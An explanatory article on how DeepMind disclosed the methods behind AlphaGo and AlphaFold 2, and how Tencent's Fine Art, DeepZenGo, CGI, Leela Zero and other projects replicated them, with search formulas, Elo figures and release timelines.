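# How other teams replicated AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, and what their speed shows

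## What did DeepMind show, and how much of the method did it disclose?

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are AI systems built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2020 it won the field's main blind test by a wide margin. Most specialists had expected both results to take years longer. Other teams then came close to or matched DeepMind's systems, some within months and others within a few years, mostly without DeepMind's code.

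The speed with which other teams replicated AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 may help show how much a laboratory gives away when it shows a result but holds back part of the method. From the result alone, rivals learn that the problem can be solved and that money spent on it may pay off. They learn much more if they can also read how the laboratory did it. Because the result and the method usually come out close together, it is hard to tell afterwards which helped rivals more.

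A *demonstration* shows publicly that an AI system can do something, whether or not anyone explains the method. The *demonstration effect* is how much faster other teams work because they know a result is possible, apart from any knowledge of how to achieve it. In a *replication*, an independent team builds a system that performs about as well as the original, using the same or a similar method. The *lag* is the time from either the demonstration or a later disclosure, such as a paper, to a replication of a stated quality.

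Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds protein structure models, described something close to the demonstration effect in a blog post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). AlQuraishi wrote that in a scientific problem, nobody knows the path to the answer, which may be a year or a century away. In an engineering problem, competent people know which pieces they need and are unsure only whether they have the resources. AlQuraishi argued that AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining hard cases of structure prediction into engineering, because the field now knew that the problem could be solved. But knowing that a solution exists doesn't tell other teams which pieces it needs, and in the same post AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind had revealed very little about them.

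### Why Go was hard, and how AlphaGo plays it

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but Go has far too many to follow. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Raising the first figure to the power of the second gives roughly the number of possible games, which is about 10^360 for Go and 10^123 for chess.

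Chess programs cut the search short and score the position they have reached. Researchers doubted that anyone could write a usable scoring function for Go. From about 2006, the better Go programs instead used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which plays out many simulated games from the current position, records how each move has fared, and spends more simulations on the moves that look good. MCTS brought Go programs to the level of a strong amateur.

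AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually to make the output right more often. The *policy network* proposes promising moves. After DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, it correctly predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. A copy of this network then improved through *self-play*, playing games against earlier versions of itself, and came to beat the original in more than 80% of games. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

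During a game each simulation moves down the tree of continuations. At every position it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that the policy network likes therefore gets an early look, and the bonus fades as visits pile up and the actual results take over. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it in two ways and mixes the scores:

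V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

Here v is the value network's estimate and z is the outcome of one fast, rough game played from that position to the end. An even mixture (λ = 0.5) worked best and won at least 95% of games against versions that used only v or only z. When the search ends, the program plays the move it visited most.

The paper also reports two findings that a rival team could not have learned from match results and would have had to discover for itself. When DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorised them, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome, so the games held far less independent data than the number of positions suggested. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each, after which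 the two errors were almost equal (0.226 and 0.234). The paper also found that the policy network trained to imitate humans worked better in the search than the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves.

Programmers compare Go programs by *Elo rating*, a scale on which the gap between two players determines their expected winning rates. In the usual form of the scale, a player d points ahead expects to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the games. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and 230 points means 79%. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other leading programs. A larger version, which ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional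 on the full board without a handicap before, and people had commonly estimated that this was at least ten years away.

### What predicting a protein's structure means

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids from genes, but measuring the shape requires X-ray crystallography or similar techniques, which can take months or years for one protein. Structure prediction means computing the positions of the atoms from the sequence. Here too, a computer cannot try every possibility. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the announcement of the CASP14 results, cites an old estimate that a typical protein has 10^300 possible shapes.

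The most useful clue comes from evolution. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences but nearly the same shape. A *multiple sequence alignment* (MSA) lines these sequences up position by position. If mutations at two positions tend to occur together, the positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that people had this idea in the 1990s, but maps of these contacts stayed poor until better statistical methods arrived from around 2010 and deep learning a few years later.

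CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested such methods every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They send out only the sequences. Teams normally have three weeks to return their models, and assessors who do not know which team is which compare these with the measured structures. The main score is *GDT_TS*:

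GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position lies within 1 ångström of the measured one, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) A model with 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score just under 84. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the scores. A model scoring around 20 is close to random, and one scoring around 50 has the right overall fold. Above 80, the details start to be right too, and from 95 a model is as good as one based on experimental data.

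At the fourteenth round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 over all targets, and 87.0 on the hardest class, the proteins with no detectable relatives of known structure. AlQuraishi had not expected most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. On the hard targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next best model stayed below 60. By AlQuraishi's count it gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets; at the previous round, in 2018, the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports that another group scored higher on only four targets. AlphaFold 2 submitted 93 models, so the targets it did not enter probably explain most of the difference between the two counts.

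In August 2020, when the assessors knew the team only as group 427, its results were so good that one of them remarked that the team had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. Lupas's group had X-ray data for a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to turn it into a structure, so there was no answer to copy. With group 427's models, Lupas's group solved the structure easily. Checks like this gave the rest of the field reason to believe the result before it knew much about the method, and a result can hardly have a demonstration effect unless people believe it.

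### Levels of disclosure

Between a bare announcement and a complete release there are several steps:

1. The result. Outsiders see what the system can do and nothing else.
2. An outline of the method, in a talk or a blog post: the main ideas and components, without the details that a programmer would need to rebuild them.
3. A full paper, which sets out the design of the networks, the training procedure and the settings, sometimes with pseudocode.
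4. Running code, meaning the program that produces moves or structures once training is over.
5. The trained weights. Without them the running code cannot perform.
6. Training code and training data, with which others can train the system again from the beginning and change it as they like.

The steps are roughly in order of how much work each saves a rival. A laboratory can skip steps, and the fifth probably saves the most, since a team with code and weights has no need to replicate anything unless it wants to alter the system or sell it when the licence forbids that. A team with only the paper must still write the program and find the hardware, which can be a great deal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a version of the Go method that also learned chess and its Japanese relative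 shogi. The paper gave the algorithm in full and reported using 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to generate the self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Few readers could have assembled that much hardware, and DeepMind itself chose not to train AlphaZero for nearly as long as its strongest Go programs.

### What DeepMind released, and when

The match dates and scores below come from *AlphaGo*, a page of game records on the website of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

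| Date | What DeepMind showed or published | Disclosure level at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | None; the match stayed private until January |
| 28 January 2016 | *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, together with the Fan Hui result | Full paper |
| 9–15 March 2016 | A stronger AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Result only for this version; full paper for the one before |
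| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | A new version wins 60 online games out of 60 | Result only |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 | Outline, in a talk |
| 19 October 2017 | Paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learns without human games | Full paper |
| 5 December 2017 | Preprint on AlphaZero, which beats a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | Full paper |
| 30 November 2020 | AlphaFold 2's results at CASP14 | Outline |
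| 15 July 2021 | AlphaFold 2 paper | Full paper, running code and weights; no training code |

DeepMind published AlphaGo's method on the same day it announced that the program had beaten a professional, six weeks before the first game against Lee Sedol. Anyone who began a Go program because of the Lee Sedol match could therefore start from a detailed paper. When DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, it promised one more paper and hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong programs of their own, as it had hoped they would after the first paper (DeepMind, 2017). But it never released AlphaGo's code or weights, so every team that followed had to write and train its own system.

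The program that won in Seoul also differed somewhat from the one described in the January paper. DeepMind did not publish the differences until nineteen months after the match, in the methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The version that beat Lee had larger networks, trained for longer and ran on 48 TPUs. Its value network learned from games played by the full program, including search, rather than from games between policy networks alone, and DeepMind repeated this step several times. The same paper lists Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. By the formula above, the later version should win about 97% of games between them. A team that rebuilt the published program exactly would therefore have had a much weaker program than the one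 that beat Lee, although the later improvements extended ideas that were already published.

The online games around New Year 2017 come closer to a pure demonstration. An unknown player using the names Magister and Master on two Go servers beat one leading professional after another. On 4 January Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, revealed that it was a new AlphaGo prototype. His statement, printed by GeekWire, was about testing the program at fast time controls, and Scientific American quoted his hope that the Go community could learn from some of the moves. This version was rated 4,858, more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee. For nine and a half months outsiders had no full account of where the gain came from. They had the records of the 60 games, and after the Ke Jie match DeepMind added 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Game records fall outside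 the six levels because, although a team can study them or train on them to learn what stronger play looks like, they don't contain the method.

In the middle of this period, David Silver, the lead researcher, outlined the method in a talk in Wuzhen during the Ke Jie match. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017), he told the audience that the current version had trained entirely on games its predecessors had played against themselves. The October paper differs slightly, stating that this version's training began from human games. Readers in May had no way to tell whether the talk or the report of it was imprecise.

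With AlphaFold 2, DeepMind reversed the order and released the results before the full method. From 30 November 2020 until 15 July 2021, seven and a half months, other teams had only the results and an outline. DeepMind's announcement described a network built around attention, a technique for weighting some parts of the input more heavily than others. The network was trained as a single system, from the sequences through to the finished structure. DeepMind said it had used about 170,000 publicly available structures for training and the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. Academic groups could see from the hardware figure that the cost was not out of reach. DeepMind said a paper would follow "in due course". AlQuraishi found the accompanying conference talk almost devoid of detail, and as late as May 2021 Lupas and colleagues could describe the method only "to the extent revealed".

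In either case, these months come closest to testing the effect of a demonstration without a paper, though the field did not start from nothing. After the 2018 round, DeepMind had published a paper on the first AlphaFold, with some of its code, and by 2020 Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that other groups had overtaken that system. It is less clear how much this helped with AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper DeepMind eventually published on AlphaFold 2, calls it a completely different model from its predecessor.

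DeepMind disclosed much more in that paper than it ever had about AlphaGo. It described the whole architecture, included pseudocode, and released the code for running the trained network. It also released the weights, at first under a licence that barred commercial use. In January 2022 it switched to a licence that allowed commercial use, according to the documentation of OpenFold, an independent reimplementation of the system. DeepMind did not release the training code or the prepared training data, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, so outsiders could run AlphaFold 2 but could not retrain it. OpenFold later supplied both the training code and the data.

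## How did Tencent's Fine Art and other company programs catch up?

The first teams that tried to match AlphaGo had DeepMind's January 2016 *Nature* paper, but not the program's code or weights. Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat, started without a Go program. A little over a year later, its program Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese) won the main tournament for Go programs. The runner-up, Japan's DeepZenGo, was developed from one of the world's best Go programs.

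### Fine Art's first year

On 28 January 2016, the day the *Nature* paper came out, the Tencent vice-president Yao Xing messaged Liu Yongsheng, an engineering manager, to ask whether he was confident about building a Go program and to suggest starting with chess if he wasn't. Liu, who went on to lead the team, told the story to the AI news site Synced in March 2017. Liu had no clear idea of how Go programs worked, so he asked for time and read about them over the Chinese New Year holiday. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted to do more research, but he promised a demo within a month. The team finished it on 4 March, and it played at about 5 kyu.

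Amateur Go players rise through the kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu, and then through the dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. A 5 kyu is an average club player. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9.

Tencent made Fine Art an official project at the end of March, after the Lee Sedol match. By the end of June the program had passed amateur 6 dan, a climb of at least ten ranks in under four months. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017), by a Taiwanese university team with a rival program, put the best programs below 6 kyu in 2006 and at roughly 6 dan in 2015. Ranks from different servers don't match exactly, but Fine Art climbed as far in about four months as the whole field had in nine years.

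From August the team tested the program under pseudonyms on Fox Go, Tencent's online Go server. It first beat a professional on 23 August, and on 4 September it won eight games in a row against another, Ko Reibun. On 1 November it began playing as Fine Art, and the next day it beat Jiang Weijie, a former world champion. Later that month it won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, and won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player.

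By 9 March 2017 Fine Art had won 406 of its 534 online games, or 76%. This figure understates its strength by then, since it covers seven months in which the program kept improving. From mid-February, according to Synced, it won around 90% of its games against national and world champions, and Quartz reported ten straight wins over Ke Jie after an update that month. One user's tally in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup* has fewer games (388 wins and 121 losses up to 18 March) but almost the same winning rate. Online games are weaker evidence than formal matches, though, because professionals have little at stake in them and often play them fast.

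Fine Art was formally tested on 18 and 19 March 2017 at the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs that the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo had held since 2007. Thirty programs entered, and Fine Art won all 11 of its games, beating DeepZenGo twice, including in the final. Yu (2017) reported for the technology site TechNode that DeepMind had declined an invitation.

A week later the two finalists each played the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap, and both won. CWI's *Densei matches* lists all the exhibition games after earlier UEC Cups, when programs still played with a handicap. From 2013 to 2016 the top two programs played eight such games against 9-dan professionals and won only four, even though they started each game with three or four extra stones on the board.

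### What Tencent took from the paper and what it added

Liu told Synced that Fine Art's overall design more or less followed the *Nature* paper. It had a policy network and a value network, chose its moves with MCTS, and trained first on human games and then on games against itself. So the team did not have to work out which components a strong program needs or how to fit them together.

Liu also claimed that the team had made the value network more accurate and found new ways of generating self-play games that gave the networks better material to learn from. As evidence, he said Fine Art handled capturing races, in which two groups of stones each try to surround the other first, much better than many other programs, but he gave no measurements. Both he and Yao promised academic papers with the technical details, but none seems to have followed. Tencent disclosed only Fine Art's results and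 an outline in interviews and blog posts, far less than DeepMind had disclosed about AlphaGo, so nobody outside Tencent can say how much of Fine Art's strength came from the published method and how much from the company's own work.

The team had 13 members, about half working on the algorithm and half on applying it. Tencent's cloud computers generated the training data. Liu said that Fine Art had a centralised version and a distributed one of similar strength, and that even the distributed version used fewer resources than DeepMind had reported. Fine Art could still have used a lot of hardware, because the larger AlphaGo in the *Nature* paper was so big. Liu's comparison also doesn't show how much computing Tencent used for training.

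The company also had access to strong players. Liu said the team found it very hard to judge how good Fine Art was or where it went wrong, and harder still once regular players could no longer beat it. Tencent hired Luo Xihe, a 9-dan professional, as a training partner, and the program played more than 100 well-known players on Fox Go. According to Liu, the professionals went through its games with the team, found mistakes and helped work out the causes, but did not write any rules into the program. A team without its own Go server could hardly have arranged hundreds of games against players that strong.

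Tencent had business reasons to pay for this. Yang's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* described the company as racing its Chinese rivals Baidu and Alibaba in AI, and Liu pointed out that Tencent's Go platform could offer a strong program to many users at once.

### Beating Ke Jie with a two-stone handicap

On 17 January 2018, Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and beat him in 77 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. Since an upgrade a week earlier, it had won 30 of 34 games against professionals at this handicap.

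In an even game, Black moves first and White receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. In a two-stone game, the weaker player takes Black and has two stones on the board before White's first move. Komi normally drops to half a point, only to prevent draws.

Tests by Wu and colleagues give an idea of what handicap stones are worth. They matched a newer version of their program against an older one, at one second per move. The newer version won 80.8% of even games, but only 50.0% when it gave two stones and 10.8% when it gave four. Two stones therefore cancelled out a lead of about 250 Elo points between those two programs. A stone is probably worth more between players as strong as Fine Art and Ke Jie, because they waste less of the advantage.

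But the handicap in the Ke Jie game may have been smaller than it sounds. The professional Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones in November 2018, and a poster in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) believed that Black had still given White 7.5 points of komi, which would make the real handicap less than two stones. The federation did not report the komi for the January games.

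Handicap games are also awkward for a program like AlphaGo, which maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. If the value network rates a position as nearly lost, all moves look about equally bad, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. Wu and colleagues addressed this by having the program evaluate positions as if komi were more favourable, which brought its estimate closer to even, and adjusting the assumed komi during the game. This raised its winning rate from 50.0% to 57.2% with two stones and from 10.8% to 18.4% with four. Whether Tencent used a similar method is unknown, but Fine Art played many handicap games on Fox Go. In October 2017 a forum user posted a count of recent ones in the *DeepZenGo thread* (2017). Fine Art had won 78% of 100 games giving two stones, 65% of 100 giving three, and 22 of 50 giving four.

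### DeepZenGo

Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, the program on which DeepZenGo was based, as a personal project. Zen won the UEC Cup three times, most recently in March 2016. On March 1 of that year, eight days before the Lee Sedol match began, Dwango, a Japanese company that runs a video-sharing site, launched the DeepZenGo project with the support of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association, according to the engineering news site fabcross for エンジニア.

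pookpooi, in *Deep Zen Go*, a forum thread, summarised the press conference. Ojima had gone to Dwango because he had neither the servers nor the means to develop deep learning on his own. Dwango lent the project its deep-learning specialist. A research group at the University of Tokyo joined in, as did the developer of Ponanza, a program that had beaten professionals at shogi.

The team aimed to beat AlphaGo within six months to a year. It estimated that AlphaGo was about 500 Elo points stronger than Zen, a gap at which Zen would win roughly one game in twenty. It expected to gain 400 points from better pattern recognition, which the policy network provides, and another 200 from other changes. Since it thought Zen already had better simulations, it believed the new program would be stronger than AlphaGo on the same hardware.

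This plan depended on the *Nature* paper, from which Ojima's team learned which part Zen lacked. But on 1 March, outsiders could only have judged AlphaGo by the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee Sedol almost 600 points higher, so even if the team was right about the gap between Zen and the earlier version, the real gap was already more than twice as large.

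In March 2016 Zen still needed a three-stone handicap to beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi. Eight months later, in November, the program played as DeepZenGo without a handicap against Cho Chikun, the winner of 74 titles, and lost 2–1 (CDRInfo (2016)). Cho said it had both strong and weak points, like a human player. It still had not reached the goal when the year was up. In the World Go Championship of March 2017, as CWI records, it lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan and beat only Iyama Yuta of Japan.

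Wu and colleagues explain that DeepZenGo lost to Mi Yuting because its value network assumed the wrong komi. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's value network for a komi of 7.5, the usual figure in computer tournaments, and other teams did the same, but the championship used 6.5. The difference rarely matters. Among the human games Wu and colleagues checked that used a komi of 6.5, only 0.78% ended with Black winning by exactly half a point. But it decided the game against Mi, in which DeepZenGo played White and its value network credited White with the extra point. One of DeepZenGo's developers proposed a patch that would score the program's fast simulated games with a komi of 5.5. Averaging those scores with the value network's estimate for 7.5 would make the program play roughly as if komi were 6.5.

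By the autumn of 2017, DeepZenGo was regularly beating professionals. A user in the *DeepZenGo thread* counted 202 wins in 216 even games (about 94%) for one version on the Tygem server in October, though each side had only ten minutes plus short extra periods. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said in May that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached about 9-dan level with techniques similar to AlphaGo's.

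### CGI, Crazy Stone and Golaxy

CGI came from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, where I-Chen Wu's laboratory had worked on Go programs since 2008. It finished sixth at the UEC Cup in March 2016. Unlike Tencent, the laboratory published its method, in a paper by Wu and colleagues, so CGI's components can be compared with DeepMind's.

| Component | AlphaGo | CGI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network: human moves predicted correctly on the KGS server | 57.0% | 56% |
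| Policy network after self-play: games won against Pachi, an open-source program | 85% | 70% |
| Self-play games generated for the value network | 30 million | 30 million |

CGI's self-play network was weaker partly because the team ran only one round of self-play training, while DeepMind ran a second with help from the value network. A modest machine with four gaming GPUs generated all 30 million games in about three weeks, and training a value network took about two weeks more.

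The laboratory also improved on the published design. AlphaGo's value network estimates the chance of winning with a komi of 7.5, while CGI's gives a separate estimate for each of 41 komi values from −12.5 to 27.5. If a self-play game ends with Black seven points ahead on the board, the network learns that Black wins with any komi below seven and loses with any above it, so each game provides training data for all 41 estimates. The researchers had to play every game to the end to count the points, whereas they could have stopped earlier if they had needed only the winner. A second output predicts who will own each point on the board. The version with both additions won 67.6% of its games against the version with an ordinary value network.

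A notice from the university, *【活動花絮】交大CGI圍棋程式擊敗紅面棋王* (2017), said that CGI had beaten a leading Taiwanese professional. It cited a magazine report that a program like AlphaGo needed more than a thousand GPUs, and said this requirement had kept academic programs below the level of strong professionals for over a year. CGI's published figures suggest that the number of GPUs was less of a barrier than it seemed, though the version that beat the professional may have used more hardware than the one in the paper.

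Rémi Coulom had fewer resources. His program Crazy Stone, one of the first to use MCTS, had won the UEC Cup four times. In early 2016, according to pookpooi, he was building a version with neural networks, had spent heavily on GPUs and was pleased with his progress. But he did not expect to catch AlphaGo, whose hardware he valued at about a million dollars. He added that the project must have cost far more, because DeepMind had also paid for failed methods that the *Nature* paper left out. Coulom and others who followed the paper avoided most of the cost of those failures. By March 2017, Liu told Synced, the established programs had all added neural networks and become much stronger.

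Golaxy appeared much later, with backing from the Beijing investment firm NCF Group. Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) reports that it launched on 12 April 2018, won 28 of 30 games against top players, and beat Ke Jie on 27 April. Its chairman, Jin Xing, said that it could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer games and could keep attacking when ahead, where AlphaGo would settle for a safe win. By then DeepMind had published the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, so Golaxy's makers had much more published work to draw on than the teams of 2016. In the same week as Ke Jie's loss, the Chinese national Go team made Fine Art its official training program.

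### Did it help to start from an old engine?

In early March 2016 the old programs were far ahead. DeepZenGo launched with a version of Zen that, according to pookpooi, already ranked 7 dan on the KGS server. Fine Art's demo, three days later, played at about 5 kyu. But by November Fine Art was winning most of its online games against Park Junghwan, while DeepZenGo was losing its match to Cho. In March 2017 Fine Art beat DeepZenGo twice in two days.

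One likely reason is that most of the strength of an AlphaGo-style program comes from its networks, which both teams had to train from scratch. Zen's developers could keep their good search and simulations, but a new team could write a usable search fairly quickly with the paper as a guide. Tencent probably also had more computing power, which complicates the comparison. At the UEC Cup, DeepZenGo ran on a single server with four GPUs, according to Uberdude, who was relaying information from Hideki Kato, Zen's other main developer. Fine Art's hardware that weekend is not known.

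Fine Art's lead was not secure either. In August 2017 twelve programs met in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, for the first World AI Go Open. In the preliminary rounds, CGI beat both Fine Art and DeepZenGo, and Fine Art beat DeepZenGo. Kato then changed some of DeepZenGo's settings, according to *Power Report (2)* (Power, 2017). The next day DeepZenGo beat Fine Art in the semifinal and CGI in the final. I-Chen Wu still called Fine Art definitely the strongest of the three, according to Gong and Guo's *China comes second in first World AI Go Open*. Single games can't establish which of several closely matched programs is strongest, and Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in another tournament final that December. But about nineteen months after the *Nature* paper, a company team with a new program, a team with an old engine and a sponsor, and a university laboratory all had programs close in strength.

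## How did Leela Zero and other open projects rebuild AlphaGo Zero?

The leading programs of August 2017 all used the method in DeepMind's first paper, which required large collections of human games. On 18 October, DeepMind announced a simpler method that needed none (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*); the *Nature* paper is dated the next day. Within seven months, a volunteer project and Facebook had each released a strong program that used the new method, with public code and weights. By June 2019, a developer at a trading firm had cut the computation needed for such a training run about fiftyfold.

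### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network in place of AlphaGo's two. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and has two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second, v, predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start random, so the first games are nonsense. Silver and colleagues then repeat self-play, training and testing in a loop.

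In self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations of MCTS before each move. At every position s along the way, a simulation takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

This is AlphaGo's old rule in full. Q, P and N again stand for a move's average result, its probability from the network and its visit count. The sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c_puct sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

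Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average result of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.10, four visits and an average result of 0. With c_puct at 1.5, A scores about 0.20 and B scores 0.30, so the next simulation tries B. With c_puct at 0.5, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.10, so it tries A. A team that rebuilds the program with the wrong constant will get a different search, even if everything else is right.

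When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the result into the Q of every move on the path that led there. Unlike AlphaGo, the program does not also play fast, rough games to the end.

After the 1,600 simulations, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, π. A move that received 800 of the visits gets a probability of 0.5. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The program also adds random noise to P at the start of each search, so that even moves the network gives a low probability may be tried. The game ends when both sides pass, one side resigns, or 722 moves have been played.

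Each position then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If v was 0.6 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and if the player won, it is 0.16. In the second term, π_a is the search's probability for move a, p_a is the network's, and the sum runs over all moves. The term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). This term discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

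The loop works because the search plays much better than the network alone. In DeepMind's final tests, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. So π is usually a better guide than p, and training the network to imitate π gives the next search a better starting point.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games.

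DeepMind ran the loop twice from scratch. The first run took three days and 4.9 million games, with a network of 20 residual blocks. (A residual block is a small group of layers with a shortcut that carries its input past them.) The second took 40 days and 29 million games, with 40 blocks. Silver and colleagues found that residual blocks added over 600 Elo points compared with AlphaGo's older type of network, and that merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. Other teams could adopt both changes without finding them by trial and error.

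### Leela Zero

By 20 October, two days after the announcement, Gian-Carlo Pascutto had rebuilt the larger network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. Pascutto already had a Go program, Leela, which used MCTS. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, calculated that the card would need 9.3 seconds for each self-play move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. At about 200 moves per game, DeepMind's 29 million games would take

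9.3 × 200 × 29,000,000 ≈ 54 billion seconds,

or about 1,700 years. Pascutto asked readers to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere.

He hadn't. The paper listed the 64 GPUs that trained the network but left out the much larger number of chips that generated the games. Pascutto had at first estimated seven years, based on the 64 GPUs. Another member of the list pointed to a claim on Reddit that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which Pascutto found much more plausible. He wanted to share the work among volunteers but expected about ten people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck. With that many, the work would still take 20 to 170 years.

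People who replied suggested starting smaller. The computation needed to evaluate a position is roughly proportional to the number of blocks and to the square of the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Álvaro Begué proposed halving both, to 20 blocks and 128 filters, which would reduce the computation by a factor of eight. Pascutto thought that 400 simulations per move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would bring the total reduction to a factor of 32. The games played by a small network could later be used to train a bigger one.

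Pascutto released Leela Zero's code on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's announcement. Its documentation describes it as a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, but adds that "you still need the network weights". To help produce them, volunteers installed a small program that played games on their graphics cards and uploaded the results to a central server.

Leela Zero also corrected a small flaw in DeepMind's design. DeepMind's input included a layer filled with ones when Black was to move and zeros when White was. Because a network of this kind fills the area beyond the board with zeros, this layer made the edge of the board easy to detect only on Black's turns. Leela Zero has a separate layer for each colour, so one of them is always filled with ones.

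One week from paper to code is very fast, and Pascutto's experience with Leela must have helped. The 60 online wins around New Year 2017 had already shown that a much stronger AlphaGo existed, but they had not been enough to start such a project. According to Silver and colleagues, that version used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, although it began from human games. Pascutto started Leela Zero only when he could read how the method worked. This timing doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the method, because the October paper also showed for the first time that a program could do without human games altogether.

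If 500 contributors had each run one card day and night, they could have repeated DeepMind's 1,700 years of computing in 1,700 / 500 = 3.4 years. Leela Zero's first training run took just over two years, but it was a different computation, mainly because its networks were smaller. In April 2018 its best network had 15 blocks and 192 filters, and evaluating it took about a fifth of the computation needed for a network with 40 blocks and 256 filters. The project also lost time because volunteers do not run their cards constantly and because, as David Wu (2020) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run.

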